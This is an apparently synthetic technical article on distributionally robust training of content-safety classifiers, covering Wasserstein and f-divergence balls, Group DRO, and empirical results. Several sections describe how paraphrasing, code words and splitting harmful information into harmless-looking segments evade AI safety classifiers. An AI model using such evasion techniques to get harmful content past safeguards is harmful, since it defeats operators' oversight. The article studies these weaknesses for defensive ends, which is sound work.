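# Distributionally robust training of content-safety classifiers

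## Content-safety classifiers and their sensitivity to rewording

A content-safety classifier scores text for harmful content and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run AI systems use these classifiers to screen what people send to a language model and what the model sends back. Rewording a harmful request can get it past the classifier, and distributionally robust training is one proposed remedy. This method fits the classifier to the worst set of examples within a chosen distance of the training set, rather than to the training set itself. Distance here measures how much change it takes to turn one set into the other. Much of the work on the method concerns images, where a small change is easy to define, such as making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. A small change to text is harder to define, and the method's value for safety classifiers depends on finding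 a usable definition.

### Inputs, scores and thresholds

A content-safety classifier takes a message, sometimes with the conversation before it, and usually returns a set of numbers. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns an overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 harm categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Many recent classifiers are guard models, which are built from language models. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) kept the first 18 of a language model's 32 layers and replaced the part that predicts the next word with two scoring parts, one for user requests and one for the assistant's responses. Each scoring part gives 14 category scores. Other guard models write a verdict in words, so a developer who wants a score has to derive it from the probability that the model assigns to the verdict.

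A classifier can screen a request before the language model answers, score the answer alone, or score the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain why their company, Anthropic, switched to scoring whole exchanges. An earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that saw only answers. Attackers got past it by having the language model answer in code words, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The replacement scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. Testers who tried to break both systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old one and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate roughly halved, though an estimate based on only 2 weaknesses is uncertain. The new system took about 50% more compute to run.

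Wherever the classifier sits, someone has to choose the threshold. Write $s(x)$ for the score of a text $x$ and $t$ for the threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{recall}(t) = P\big(s(x)\ge t \mid x \text{ harmful}\big), \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = P\big(s(x)\ge t \mid x \text{ harmless}\big).$$

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold $t$ can only raise both, so recall means little without the FPR. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of harmless items, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. At default settings, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly matched it on requests, by a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, but under the 5%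 limit it caught only 46.6%. The scores of such reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless items also misses many harmful ones.

Operators often want a false positive rate far below 5%. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of a collection of logged chatbot conversations. But a classifier can easily have a low false positive rate if it flags little. On the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), the open guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

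### Learning wording in place of meaning

Developers normally fit a classifier by empirical risk minimization, a principle that Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out for learning in general. Given $n$ training texts $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ (harmful or harmless), training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

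The loss $L$ is large when the score disagrees with the label. In practice it is a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy, because the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot use it. If there are enough training texts and future messages come from the same source, a low average loss on the training texts makes a low average loss on new messages likely.

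However, nothing in the formula refers to meaning. If the word "kill" appears in 40 of 1,000 training messages, always in a threat, a classifier that has learned to detect the word and one that has learned to detect the intention to hurt someone do equally well on those 40 messages, and the average loss does not favor either. The word-based classifier will pass a threat that avoids the word, and it will flag "how to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) cites this question from XSTest, a test set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Adding two such programming questions to the training set helps a little, but they make up only about 0.2% of the average, so the trained classifier may still get them wrong.

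Trained guard models have the same weakness. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which one guard model scored the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety, but scored another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41. With a 0.5 threshold, the second refusal would be classified as unsafe. The word "unsafe" is a likely cause of the lower score.

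A developer who knows which words mislead a classifier can add training examples that break the association between those words and the label. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes doing this for names of groups of people, which a classifier can learn to treat as signs of hatred. The company generated 69,000 sentences from templates, inserting groups to make hateful sentences and inanimate objects to make harmless ones. For an earlier version of the model, average performance on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method requires developers to notice the problem before they can correct it.

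### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training hands the search for misleading examples to an algorithm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the data (in practice, the training set) and $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may make to an example. The inner maximization searches for the permitted change to each example that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the changed examples. Training alternates between the two by altering a batch of examples, updating the parameters on the altered batch, and then altering the next batch against the updated model.

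The method is attractive because a small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change to the example can cause a large loss. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their best model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

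For text, $x+\delta$ becomes a rewritten sentence, and $S$ becomes a set of permitted rewrites. Researchers had already built many attacks of this kind on text classifiers when Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) adapted the approach to toxicity detection in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. Their attack, ToxicTrap, changed a few words or characters in abusive comments and got over 98% of them past classifiers that assign several labels at once. Training on the altered comments made the classifiers harder to fool, even with some attacks not used in training.

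In all of this the adversary handles each example separately, under the same limit every time. Distributionally robust optimization lets it alter the distribution as a whole:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\,:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The adversary now picks a distribution $Q$ whose distance $D$ from the training distribution is at most $\rho$. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions reachable by moving examples within a limit on total transport cost. The cost function determines which changes count as plausible, and the radius $\rho$ determines how much change to allow (*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, 2026).

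An adversary whose changes are limited only on average can make large changes to some messages and small changes to others. Suppose four harmful messages need changes of size 0.1, 0.3, 1.4 and 3.0 to get past the classifier. If each change can be at most 0.5, the adversary gets two messages through. If the changes only have to average at most 0.5, they can total 2.0, and the adversary gets three messages through with a total of 1.8. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern for images, where the attacker slightly changes those near the decision boundary and uses the rest of the permitted total on those farther away. If the limit applies to the largest single change instead of the average, the problem reduces to the one Mądry and colleagues posed.

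Bai and colleagues also put an infinite penalty on changing an example's label. This is a very weak assumption for photographs, since a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. It is a strong assumption for text, where it means that every rewrite the adversary is allowed to make is as harmful as the original.

### Evidence from four moderation services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, measured how much ordinary rewording changes the output of commercial classifiers. They tested OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API, the moderation function of Google Cloud Natural Language, and Clarifai's text moderation model. All four are closed, so the researchers could only submit text and record the results. They divided Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments, into four datasets by whether a comment mentioned gender, ethnicity,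 disability or sexual orientation. They also collected 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit.

The study reworded the comments in two ways. In back-translation, a program translated one randomly chosen sentence of a comment into German and back into English. In the paraphrase test, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the comment. Neither method searched for wording that would fool a particular classifier, so a determined attacker should be able to fool the classifiers more often. For three of the services, a comment counted as unsafe if any category score reached 0.5. For OpenAI's, the study used the flag that the service returned.

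Their measure is the difference between the share of comments flagged before and after rewording. With $C(x)=1$ for a flagged comment, $C(x)=0$ otherwise, and $x^*$ for the reworded version of $x$,

$$f = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}[C(x^*)]\,\big|.$$

This is a net figure. If 20 comments out of 100 lose their flag and 20 others gain one, $f$ is zero although 40 verdicts have changed. So the share of changed verdicts is at least $f$ and may be much higher. The table gives the lowest and highest values of $f$ across the five datasets, in percentage points.

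| Service | Back-translation | Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.7–5.7 | 20.1–31.8 |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6 | 7.3–14.4 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 2.8–6.4 | 8.8–17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9 | 5.4–12.8 |

Back-translation had little effect, perhaps because it changed only one sentence per comment. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on every service and dataset, and it affected OpenAI's service most on all five datasets. The net figures don't show how lopsided the changes were. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before, and Perspective and Clarifai also passed most of what they had flagged. Google's cloud service changed its verdicts about equally in both directions, so $f$ probably understates its instability most.

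Some of those comments no longer deserved a flag, though. GPT-3.5 tends to clean up rude language, and in a rude comment the language may be most of the harm. When it changed "You are a bad man" to "You are not a good person", all four services stopped flagging the sentence, though its meaning was nearly the same. But another paraphrase turned "nasty woman" into "fierce woman", which is closer to a compliment. Achara and Chhabra checked harmful comments by hand and found that paraphrasing had made 19 of 200 from Jigsaw and 16 of 100 from Reddit harmless. OpenAI's service stopped flagging 65% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged. Subtracting the 16% that became harmless suggests that about half of the flagged comments got through with their harm intact. This estimate is rough because the hand check started from comments that really were harmful, and some of the flagged ones may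 never have been. Still, politeness alone does not seem to explain the result.

These figures are dated. The OpenAI model tested, text-moderation-007, has a shutdown date of 27 October 2025 on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, and Perspective API will run only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The weakness persists, at least in guard models. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrases reversed verdicts in all six open models they examined.

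### Three kinds of change

Distributionally robust training is best suited to rewording that preserves meaning. The original and the paraphrase deserve the same label, and we can reasonably hope to find a distance measure under which they are close. But the hand check found that between one in ten and one in six paraphrases were no longer harmful. Training a classifier to flag those would teach it to flag harmless text.

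An unfamiliar kind of attack may keep the harmful purpose but change almost everything else about the text. Examples include the code words that defeated Anthropic's earlier output classifier, and riddles and metaphors that stand in for a dangerous subject. A radius large enough to include every such disguise would probably also include many innocent texts, and a developer who has never seen the disguise has little basis for choosing a cost function that would place it close to the training data.

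Harm spread over several steps is a different problem. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes attacks that break harmful information into harmless-looking segments and have the language model put them back together. A classifier that passes a single segment may be correct, because the segment is harmless on its own. In that case, the adversary in the training problem has no error to find, however large the radius. The unit being labeled has to change. Cunningham and colleagues label the whole exchange, which can catch pieces that come together within one conversation, but a classifier that scores one exchange at a time cannot detect harm whose pieces are spread over separate conversations.

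## Neighbourhoods of a distribution, by moving examples or by reweighting them

In distributionally robust optimization, the adversary chooses a distribution from an ambiguity set, usually a ball of a given radius around the training distribution. Researchers measure distance in two main ways. Transport distances measure how much the examples themselves change, so the adversary can replace a training prompt with a reworded one. Most f-divergences measure only changes in how much each example counts, so the adversary can make a difficult prompt count five times as much but cannot change its wording. People who try to evade a safety classifier write new text, which transport distances can represent. But reweighting is easier to compute, and researchers have tried it on toxicity classifiers and language models.

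### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

A transport distance starts from a ground cost $d(z,z')$ for changing one labeled example $z=(x,y)$ into another example $z'=(x',y')$. To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, we also need a coupling, which is a plan for how much probability to move from each example in $P$ to each example in $Q$. Formally, a coupling is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ alone follows $P$ and $z'$ alone follows $Q$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) compares the distributions to two piles of sand and the coupling to instructions for reshaping one pile into the other.

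The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty.$$

For example, let $P$ put half its probability on each of two prompts, A and B, and let $Q$ put half on each of their rewordings, A′ and B′. Turning A into A′ costs 0.2 and turning B into B′ costs 0.4, while the crossed moves cost 0.9 (A to B′) and 0.8 (B to A′). Matching each prompt with its own rewording costs 0.3 on average and crossing them costs 0.85, so $W_1=0.3$. A higher order makes long moves count for more. Here $W_2$ is the square root of the average of 0.04 and 0.16, which is about 0.32. At order infinity only the longest move matters, and $W_\infty=0.4$:

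$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi} d(z,z').$$

The term "ess sup" means the largest cost in the plan, ignoring moves that carry no probability.

The transport ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. Because $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ increases, raising $p$ with $\varepsilon$ fixed never enlarges the ball.

### Fixed labels and uneven budgets

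Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use a ground cost with the same infinite penalty on label changes as Bai and colleagues:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}c(x,x') & \text{if } y=y',\\ +\infty & \text{if } y\ne y'.\end{cases}$$

Here $c(x,x')$ is the cost of changing the text alone. Without the infinite cost of changing a label, the adversary could relabel a harmful prompt as harmless without changing its text, and a classifier that correctly flagged the prompt would count as wrong. The infinite cost prevents this, but it also fixes the proportion of harmful examples. If 5% of the training messages are harmful, 5% are harmful in every distribution in the ball. Unlike a reweighting ball, a transport ball of this kind therefore cannot represent a surge in harmful traffic.

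Order infinity limits the largest single change, which is the case that reduces to adversarial training:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x':\,c(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

To see why, take any $Q$ in the ball. Some plan reaches it by moving each example at most $\varepsilon$, so no example's loss exceeds the maximum in its neighbourhood. The left side therefore cannot exceed the right. Conversely, moving each example to the highest-loss point in its neighbourhood produces a distribution in the ball, so the two sides are equal. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) gives this equality as a lemma, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves it for a distance that forbids any change of label.

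At finite order, the limit of $\varepsilon^p$ applies only to the average of $c(x,x')^p$, so the adversary can move some examples further than others, starting with those that need the smallest $c(x,x')$ to cause an error. Le and colleagues describe this as a fractional knapsack problem, "fractional" because the adversary may move part of an example's probability and leave the rest in place. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ training examples, there is one in which at most one example is split in two and all the others move whole.

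### Balls that only change the weights

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same example:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],\qquad f \text{ convex},\; f(1)=0.$$

Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. For a training set of $n$ examples with losses $L_i$, the adversary picks weights $r_i\ge 0$ that average 1:

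$$\sup_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_iL_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i)\le\delta,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1.$$

With ten examples, a KL radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise one example's share of the total weight from 10% to about 26%. A radius of $\log 10\approx 2.3$ lets it put all the weight on one example.

Group DRO restricts the adversary further. The developer sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary may change only how much each group counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, allow any mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, so training minimizes

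$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Developers can define groups using what they know about misleading patterns. For example, a toxicity classifier may wrongly associate mentions of Muslims with abuse, so one group might be harmless comments that mention Muslims.

Neither a KL ball nor Group DRO can give weight to a text that is missing from the training set. Group DRO only mixes existing examples, and the KL divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ gives probability to a text to which $P$ gives none. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, balls based on some other f-divergences (total variation, reversed KL and Neyman) can include new points, although much of the literature adds a condition that excludes them. Even without that condition, these balls model rewording poorly because they treat a light paraphrase the same as gibberish. Gao and Kleywegt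 point out that for the reversed KL divergence, the radius alone determines how much probability can move to new points, however extreme those points are.

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the problem with the brightness of the pixels in a photograph. They compare a reduced-contrast copy with the true image and with a version too dark to make out. The KL divergence from the copy is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the copy large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. This happens because KL divergence compares the number of pixels at each brightness level separately, without accounting for how alike neighboring levels look. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ correctly places the true image closer to the copy, at 30.7, than the dark one, at 84.0.

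*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) relates the two kinds of ball by attaching a weight to each point. The f-divergence ball then becomes a transport problem in which moving a point has infinite cost and changing its weight has finite cost. If both costs were finite, the adversary could both move points and reweight them.

The right radius depends on its purpose. If it is meant to account for chance in which examples were collected, it can shrink as the training set grows. Reweighting has a statistical advantage for this purpose. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) contrasts guarantees for f-divergence balls, which tighten at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, with guarantees for transport balls, which tighten at $n^{-1/k}$ in $k$ dimensions. The transport rate is extremely slow for texts represented by vectors of several hundred numbers. If the radius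 is meant to defend against attackers who reword their prompts, it should stay fixed, because how much they reword doesn't depend on how much data the developer has collected.

### Ten harmful prompts

Suppose a training set contains ten harmful prompts and the classifier flags all of them. Each prompt has a nearest rewording that is still harmful but gets past the classifier, and the distances to these rewordings are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The table shows the highest error rate that each adversary can cause with a transport radius of 0.3.

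| Adversary | Limit | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reweighting | None | 0% |
| Transport, $p=\infty$ | Each change costs at most 0.3 | 20% |
| Transport, $p=2$ | Squared costs total at most 0.9 | 38% |
| Transport, $p=1$ | Costs total at most 3.0 | 52% |

Reweighting gives 0% because a weighted average of ten zeros is zero. At order infinity, the adversary gets the two prompts that need the smallest changes past the classifier. At order 1, it moves the five prompts that need the smallest changes a total distance of 2.8, then uses the remaining 0.2 to move one sixth of the next prompt's weight. This means that one in six of the people who would have sent that prompt send a reworded version instead.

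Moving the prompts does not always cause errors. With a radius of 0.1 and order infinity, the error rate is still zero, because a prompt must move at least 0.2 to evade the classifier. With the same radius and order 1, the adversary can move the prompts by a total of 1.0, which is exactly enough for the first three to evade the classifier, so the error rate is 30%.

Reweighting can still influence training when the classifier makes no errors, because training minimizes a surrogate loss rather than the error rate. Suppose the classifier gives nine of the prompts a score of 0.99 and the tenth a score of 0.55, with a threshold of 0.5. The average cross-entropy loss is about 0.07. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.1 can raise it to about 0.16 by giving the tenth prompt more weight, so training against that adversary places more emphasis on raising the tenth score.

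This influence fades as the losses approach zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a task in which words like "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. When they trained until the model fitted the training data almost perfectly, accuracy on the worst group in the test set was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with Group DRO. When they stopped training early, while some groups still had a substantial training loss, the figures were 66.0% and 77.7%.

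### Reweighting and the error rate

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a more general result about adversaries that can reweight each example separately within an f-divergence ball. Their first theorem takes the error rate itself as the loss. Every mistake then counts the same, so the adversary shifts as much weight as it can onto the mistakes, and it makes no difference which examples they are. The worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate $e$. For the Pearson divergence, a short calculation gives

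$$e_{\text{worst}}=\min\Big\{1,\;e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}\Big\}.$$

With $\delta=0.25$, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case rate of 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case rate, so both criteria choose the same classifier. The exception at this $\delta$ is among classifiers with ordinary error rates of 80% or more, which all have a worst-case rate of 100% because the adversary can put all the weight on their mistakes.

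The second theorem covers surrogate losses, including cross-entropy, under stronger assumptions. The function $f$ must be differentiable, the training distribution must be known exactly, and the classifier may be any measurable function. Then at least one solution of the robust problem makes the same decisions as the classifier with the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution.

A third theorem applies to limited data and to real models, including neural networks that output a single score. Any stationary point of robust training (a point where training can settle) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Hu and colleagues warn that this makes the classifier sensitive to outliers. In moderation data, many of the highest-loss examples may be mislabelled, and reweighting would emphasize them.

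Robust methods can still help where these theorems don't apply. The second theorem's assumptions don't hold for a network trained on limited data, so a steeper loss can produce a different and better classifier. The theorems also assume that the adversary can weight each example separately, so they fail when all the examples in a group share one weight. For example, two classifiers might each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 comments. If one makes all its mistakes in a group of 100 comments and the other spreads them evenly across groups, both have an ordinary error rate of 10%, but their worst-group error rates are 100% and 10%.

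Hu and colleagues tested this on newsgroup posts sorted into seven categories, with an adversary that could change the mix of topics. The worst-case error rate was 35.6% with ordinary training, 37.8% with separate weights for each post and 31.1% with weights shared by topic. Sharing weights also raised the ordinary error rate from 19.0% to 23.3%.

The theorems also do not apply to adversaries that move examples. Suppose a second classifier flags all ten prompts, like the one in the ten-prompt example, but can be evaded only by changes with a transport cost of 3.0. Both classifiers have the same worst-case error rate under reweighting. Against a transport adversary with order 1 and radius 0.3, the worst-case error rate is 52% for the first classifier and 10% for the second. Even with transport, however, a lower worst-case surrogate loss does not guarantee a lower worst-case error rate. Le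 and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy, a classifier with a worst-case error rate close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error rate of zero.

### Results on toxicity classifiers

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) replaces the adversary's separate weights with a language model. The method, P-DRO, trains this model to give high probability to labeled texts on which the classifier does badly, while a KL limit keeps it close to the original data. The classifier trains only on the existing examples, weighted using the adversary's probabilities. The adversary could in principle generate new texts for training, but a poor generator might produce unrealistic ones.

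P-DRO was tested on two collections of tweets. The tweets were grouped by label and by variety of English, which another program had estimated. P-DRO did not use the groups in training. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| KL ball, separate weights | 54.1% | 17.5% |
| P-DRO | 69.1% | 30.3% |
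| Group DRO with known groups | 74.5% | 55.2% |

Weighting each tweet separately made almost no difference, as the theorems of Hu and colleagues suggest. P-DRO did better, possibly because a language model gives similar texts similar probabilities, so their weights change together. Its gain on the larger collection is uncertain, since the results there had a standard deviation of 10 points. Group DRO did best on the worst group, but it needs group labels, and it lowered average accuracy on the larger collection from 81.6% to 72.4%.

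Weighting each example separately can sometimes help, however. Michel and colleagues built an artificial test by adding "so ," to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on the added word, and its accuracy on the worst group was 2%. Reweighting each review separately raised this to 28%, and P-DRO raised it to 35%.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 online comments to study other effects of Group DRO. Groups were defined by the identity a comment mentioned and its toxicity label. One measure was the chance that a toxic comment mentioning no identity would score as more toxic than a harmless comment mentioning a particular one. Group DRO raised this chance for all eight identities tested. For comments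 mentioning white people, it rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

But better ranking did not mean fewer mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. After ordinary training, the error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no identity. After Group DRO, the gap was 20.5 points. Group DRO also gave 3.3% of the harmless comments mentioning white people a toxicity score above 0.99, while ordinary training gave none of them a score that high. A system that automatically removes comments with very high scores would remove these.

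The scores also became less reliable as probabilities. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.3 to 13.4 percentage points. This matters if an operator sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Setting aside the least confident 30% of decisions cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75% with ordinary training, but with Group DRO the error rate on the remaining decisions rose as more were set aside.

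This test may not show Group DRO at its best. Comments that mentioned no identity still received 83% of the group weight, so the method did not concentrate on the rare groups as intended. Some of those groups were also very small; only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people.

Surana also tested the ordinary classifier on a collection of social media posts. There, the chance that a toxic text scored higher than a harmless one fell from 0.94 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. Reweighting the original comments would not have added any such posts to the training data.

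### Reweighting attacks on language models

Another option is to move the examples first and then reweight the results. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called WARDEN. It trains language models to refuse harmful requests, so its results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. WARDEN builds on existing adversarial training methods. Two of these, CAT and CAPO, change the embeddings of a harmful prompt (the vectors the model uses to represent it) to make a harmful answer more likely. A third, MixAT, also changes the words. All three then average the losses on the altered prompts, and WARDEN replaces this average with the worst case in a KL ball.

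Searching over every possible weighting would be slow, but convex duality reduces the problem to a search for a single number, $\lambda$:

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\Big\}=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\}.$$

Here $P_n$ is the training set, and $\kappa$ is a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 2.7 times the weight when $\lambda+\kappa=2$ and about 55 times when $\lambda+\kappa=0.5$. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model, and the other recomputes the best value at every step.

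Zhang and colleagues tested four language models on 40 harmful requests, presented directly, through jailbreaks written by people and through two automated attacks. They also checked performance on 40 simple harmless queries. The table shows selected results, first for the base method and then with WARDEN.

| Model and base method | Treatment of $\lambda$ | Average attack success | Harmless queries |
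|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.25% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Recomputed | 6.25% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | Learned | 1.25% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |

Reweighting reduced attack success in most of the settings tested, but sometimes by making the model worse at handling harmless queries. The 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B with CAT is much less impressive given that performance on harmless queries fell to 65%. The Mistral-7B result is more convincing, since the model handled only one fewer of the 40 harmless queries. Even there, reweighting accounts for the smaller part of the improvement, because CAPO alone cut attack success from the original model's 85% to 44%.

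The strength of the reweighting also needs tuning. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, a radius of about 0.1 worked best, and larger values made attacks more successful, perhaps because training concentrated on too few prompts. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting.

Zhang and colleagues caution that emphasizing the hardest known attacks does not guarantee robustness to very different ones. WARDEN relies on its base method to find all the altered prompts, and the base methods CAT and CAPO search under the same limit for every prompt. With either one, the KL ball can give a difficult prompt more weight but cannot move it further, whereas a transport ball of finite order could.

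## Training against the worst distribution in a transport neighbourhood

Training against a transport ball means choosing the classifier whose loss is smallest under the worst distribution in the ball:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P_n,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,z)\big].$$

Here $P_n$ is again the training set, and $W_c$ is the transport distance for a ground cost $c$, without the final root. If $c$ is the squared distance, the neighbourhood is a $W_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt\rho$. No program can search all the distributions in the ball directly, because people can reword a single prompt in countless ways and each rewording can have any share of the probability. But the search has an equivalent form, called the dual, that handles the examples one at a time. For each example, the adversary looks for the altered input that maximizes the loss minus a constant $\gamma$ times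 the transport cost.

### Deriving the dual

Start by describing $Q$ through the plan that produces it. The plan spreads the probability of each training example $z_i$ over a distribution of destinations $Q_i$, and $Q$ is the average of these. The adversary's problem becomes

$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[L(\theta,z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[c(z,z_i)\big]\le\rho.$$

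Only the shared budget $\rho$ now connects the examples. To separate them, put a price $\gamma\ge0$ on transport. Any plan within the budget leaves an unspent amount that is zero or more, so adding $\gamma$ times that amount cannot lower the total:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[L(\theta,z)\big]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[L(\theta,z)-\gamma c(z,z_i)\big].$$

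Each term in the last sum concerns a single example. An average over destinations cannot exceed the value at the best destination, which is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_i)=\sup_{z}\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma c(z,z_i)\big\}.$$

So for every $\gamma$, the worst-case loss is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training set. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

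$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P_n,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(\theta,z)\big]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_i)\Big\}.$$

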